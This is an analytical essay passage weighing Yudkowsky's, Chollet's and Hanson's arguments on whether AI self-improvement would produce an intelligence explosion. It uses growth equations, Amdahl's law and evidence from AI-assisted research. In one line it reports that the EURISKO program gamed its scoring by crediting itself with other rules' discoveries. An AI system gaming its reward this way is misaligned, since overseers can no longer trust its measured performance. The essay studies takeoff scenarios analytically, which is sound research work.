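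Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, makes a better argument. Yudkowsky quotes it at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet argues that a mind is one part of a larger system, so when it improves, other parts hold it back. As science grows, researchers need longer training, know narrower fields and have more trouble coordinating. He calls science perhaps the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he agrees that self-improvement can speed up problem-solving, but expects a new bottleneck to appear each time. His argument explains how self-improvement can be real and useful without accelerating without limit, and it fits the falling research productivity that Bloom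 and colleagues measured.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objects that many of these bottlenecks come from human brains. Every child has to learn from scratch, and scientists can share ideas only by talking and writing, whereas an AI could copy what another AI knows. He cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online, as evidence that large groups of people waste much of their combined ability.

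Chollet had also argued that no general intelligence exists, because no method beats chance on every possible problem. Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains patterns, and that a simple rule can learn a wide range of them. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a chance of about two-thirds that the next flip is heads. It needs no advance knowledge of the coin and works for any bias. Yudkowsky thinks people are much more general learners than this rule, and sees no reason why they should be the most general possible.

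His favorite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed thousands of years of human Go knowledge after three days of playing against itself. This is strong evidence that a machine can beat the best human players without using the knowledge humans have accumulated about the game. But the program had a perfect simulator of Go, and scientists have nothing like that for most of nature.

Yudkowsky also estimates the effect of running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times as fast. They would have to choose smaller experiments, but he guesses that progress might still become 50 times as fast. He estimates that making their computers 1,000 times as fast would raise the pace at most fivefold. By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold gain requires thinking to take up about 98% of the work today, while a fivefold gain from computers requires computing to take up about 80%. These shares add up to more than 100%,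 so both can't be true of a fixed list of tasks. The estimates are compatible only if researchers can replace some computing with thought or the reverse, so they already assume an answer to whether thinking can replace trials.

MIRI's reply counters the claim that progress is linear with a graph of world output, which has grown exponentially. But output also grows when there are more workers and machines. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. It finds strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it doubles in 50 years, by which time its growth rate has fallen from 2% to 1%.

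This supports Chollet on productivity, though productivity is an imperfect measure of scientific knowledge. In 2008, Yudkowsky wasn't sure humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history. In 2017 he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, and blamed human bureaucracies. An AI might avoid the bureaucracy, but if good ideas are getting harder to find, it would face the same difficulty.

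### A fixed brain

Yudkowsky's main argument against using science as a guide divides the work behind any discovery into five levels.

| Level | In human history | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Process that builds the mind | natural selection | programmers, later the AI itself |
| The mind | brain circuitry | the AI's algorithms |
| Methods | mathematics, the scientific method | its ways of investigating |
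| Knowledge | how gravity works | what it has learned |
| Particular problems | building a bridge | writing a better memory algorithm |

Scientists have improved the lower three levels enormously, but the upper two have barely changed. When an AI installs its new memory algorithm in itself, work at the bottom level changes the top one. Yudkowsky describes this as replacing

y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y)

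In the first equation, a fixed mind's results depend only on how long it has worked, while in the second, the mind's results determine how fast it works. Moving from the first equation to the second turns the straight line f(t) = t into exponential growth, the slower curve f(t) = √t into y = t²/4, and f(t) = t² into a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky uses these equations to explain why we shouldn't expect past trends to simply continue, but he doesn't believe anyone can describe a real AI by solving them.

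He then argues from evolution that the curve for AI should be steep. Natural selection kept improving brains for hundreds of millions of years without insight, and the later steps towards humans did not take longer and longer. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. If blind selection could improve brains at a steady or rising pace, and unchanging brains could then produce exponential growth in technology, he finds it hard to believe that combining the two processes would produce progress at a human pace.

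*Why AI may not foom* replies that evolution could also add neurons and pack them more densely, whereas an AI confined to its own computer can improve only its software. The other half of the argument has a similar weakness, because human brains have changed little over the last ten thousand years but their number has grown more than a thousandfold. The growth of technology is therefore poor evidence of what a fixed amount of thinking can do.

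### How narrow is the keyhole?

Yudkowsky concludes that a closed loop should "either flatline or blow up", since only an exact law of diminishing returns would produce a soft takeoff. His example of a flatline is Lenat's program EURISKO, which in 1981 designed an odd fleet that won Lenat a national war-game tournament. EURISKO also improved some of the rules it used for finding new rules, and the improved rules made a few more improvements before progress stopped. One rule got a high score by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made.

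Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why EURISKO's predecessor, AM, had worked at first. AM stored mathematical ideas as very short programs, and a small change to one often produced another sensible idea. With longer programs, most changes produced nonsense. Yudkowsky concludes that EURISKO was far too weak to keep improving itself. Lenat decided that such programs knew too little about the world, and spent decades on Cyc, a huge collection of hand-written facts. Hanson took Lenat's conclusion seriously because it suggests that an AI would also need to accumulate many details. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. Today's language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky, since they needed a vast amount of human knowledge but learned it from text without anyone writing it out as rules.

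One failed program can't show how narrow the keyhole is. For this, suppose an AI's capability A improves at the rate

dA/dt = Aᵖ

As with Tadepalli's return on efficiency, p = 1 gives steady exponential growth, and higher values give faster-than-exponential growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls this a knife-edge and objects that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from a value above 1. Growth continues even below 1. Ord lists the results for many functions, and for p = 0.5 capability grows with the square of time, without limit. Growth stops only if the improvements run out, as they did for the self-improving compiler.

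A takeoff can also be gradual without growth being exactly exponential. Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before, so we can calculate which values of p keep the pace fairly steady over a given amount of growth.

| Growth in capability | p if the doubling time changes at most twofold | p if it changes at most tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 0.50 to 1.50 | −0.66 to 2.66 |
| about 1,000-fold | 0.89 to 1.11 | 0.63 to 1.37 |
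| about 1,000,000-fold | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.83 to 1.17 |

The range of conditions that gives steady doubling is therefore wide for the first few doublings and narrow for a millionfold gain. *Why AI may not foom* states the same condition in terms of difficulty. The doubling time stays constant only if each doubling is twice as hard as the last. It stays within a factor of two over a thousandfold gain only if each doubling is between about 1.85 and 2.16 times as hard as the last.

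The essay also criticizes Yudkowsky for describing a whole chain of equations folded together but writing down only one. It finds a very sharp takeoff with two equations, in which the AI's ability and its methods each improve at a rate proportional to the product of the two. If both start at 1 and grow equally, each obeys dA/dt = A². Combining Yudkowsky's levels in this way can turn two modest effects into an explosive one, which supports his argument better than his single equation does.

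He is on weaker ground if the loop also receives resources from outside. Suppose these grow exponentially at a rate g, as the supply of researchers and chips has, so that

dA/dt = Aᵖ × eᵍᵗ

For any p below 1, capability then settles into exponential growth at a rate of g/(1 − p), without requiring an exact law of diminishing returns. If resources grow at 20% a year, capability grows at 40% with a p of 0.5 and at 100% with a p of 0.8. This is roughly how economists explain steady growth in technology even as ideas get harder to find. The keyhole is narrow only for a loop that no longer depends on growing outside resources, so whether an AI could supply itself, which Yudkowsky and Hanson dispute, also affects how fast it would improve.

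### Choosing an abstraction

In the comments on Yudkowsky's argument, Hanson wrote that one can describe almost anything new as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on the abstractions one chooses. He added that farming and industry had also opened up new ways to grow, and asked how similar those changes were to an AI changing its own design. Yudkowsky answered that a description too coarse to include the new feedback loop can't be used to predict its effects. He compared using such a description to applying the gas laws to a gas that has collapsed into a black hole.

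Hanson made his case more fully in "Test Near, Apply Far", two days after Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that people can easily invent an abstraction that fits one distant event, so they should first show that it is useful in cases they know well. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only ideas that had been tested before it appeared. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it.

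Hanson's rule is sensible, but his own account of growth modes barely meets it, because it rests on two transitions. Yudkowsky's idea of recursion met it less well in 2008, because both of the nearby examples he gave, EURISKO and the compiler, had stalled. AI companies now provide many more examples. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In the paper's model, this favors a runaway loop, but the data come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

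### If AI does part of the research

AI now does much of the work at AI companies, but people still direct it. These writers would have predicted different things for this period. Drexler's account fits best so far, because the gains have come from many tools, they are uneven, and people still set the goals. Hall would have expected little feedback until there were many AIs at the level of research scientists, and he underestimated how early AIs would be useful as programmers.

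Chollet would have expected new bottlenecks to absorb most of the gain. Some have appeared, such as the time people need to review AI-written code, but METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled is hard to reconcile with linear progress. If that pace now stays constant while AI does more of the work, his argument will look much better. Hanson would have expected rival companies to speed up too as methods leak between them, but METR's figure covers only one company. His next growth mode would also require the doubling time of the world economy to fall from years to months.

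Yudkowsky expected people to improve an early AI through "the usual human idiom" of one insight leading to another, without any benefit from recursion. The explosion would come once the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. The present period doesn't quite match this, because AI already seems to be speeding up its own development while people do much of the theory. But a doubled pace of development doesn't refute him, since he was mainly predicting what happens after AI takes over the theory. If AI's doubling time then changed by only a few percent each round for many rounds, without a growing supply of chips from outside, that would be the gradual takeoff he thought so unlikely.
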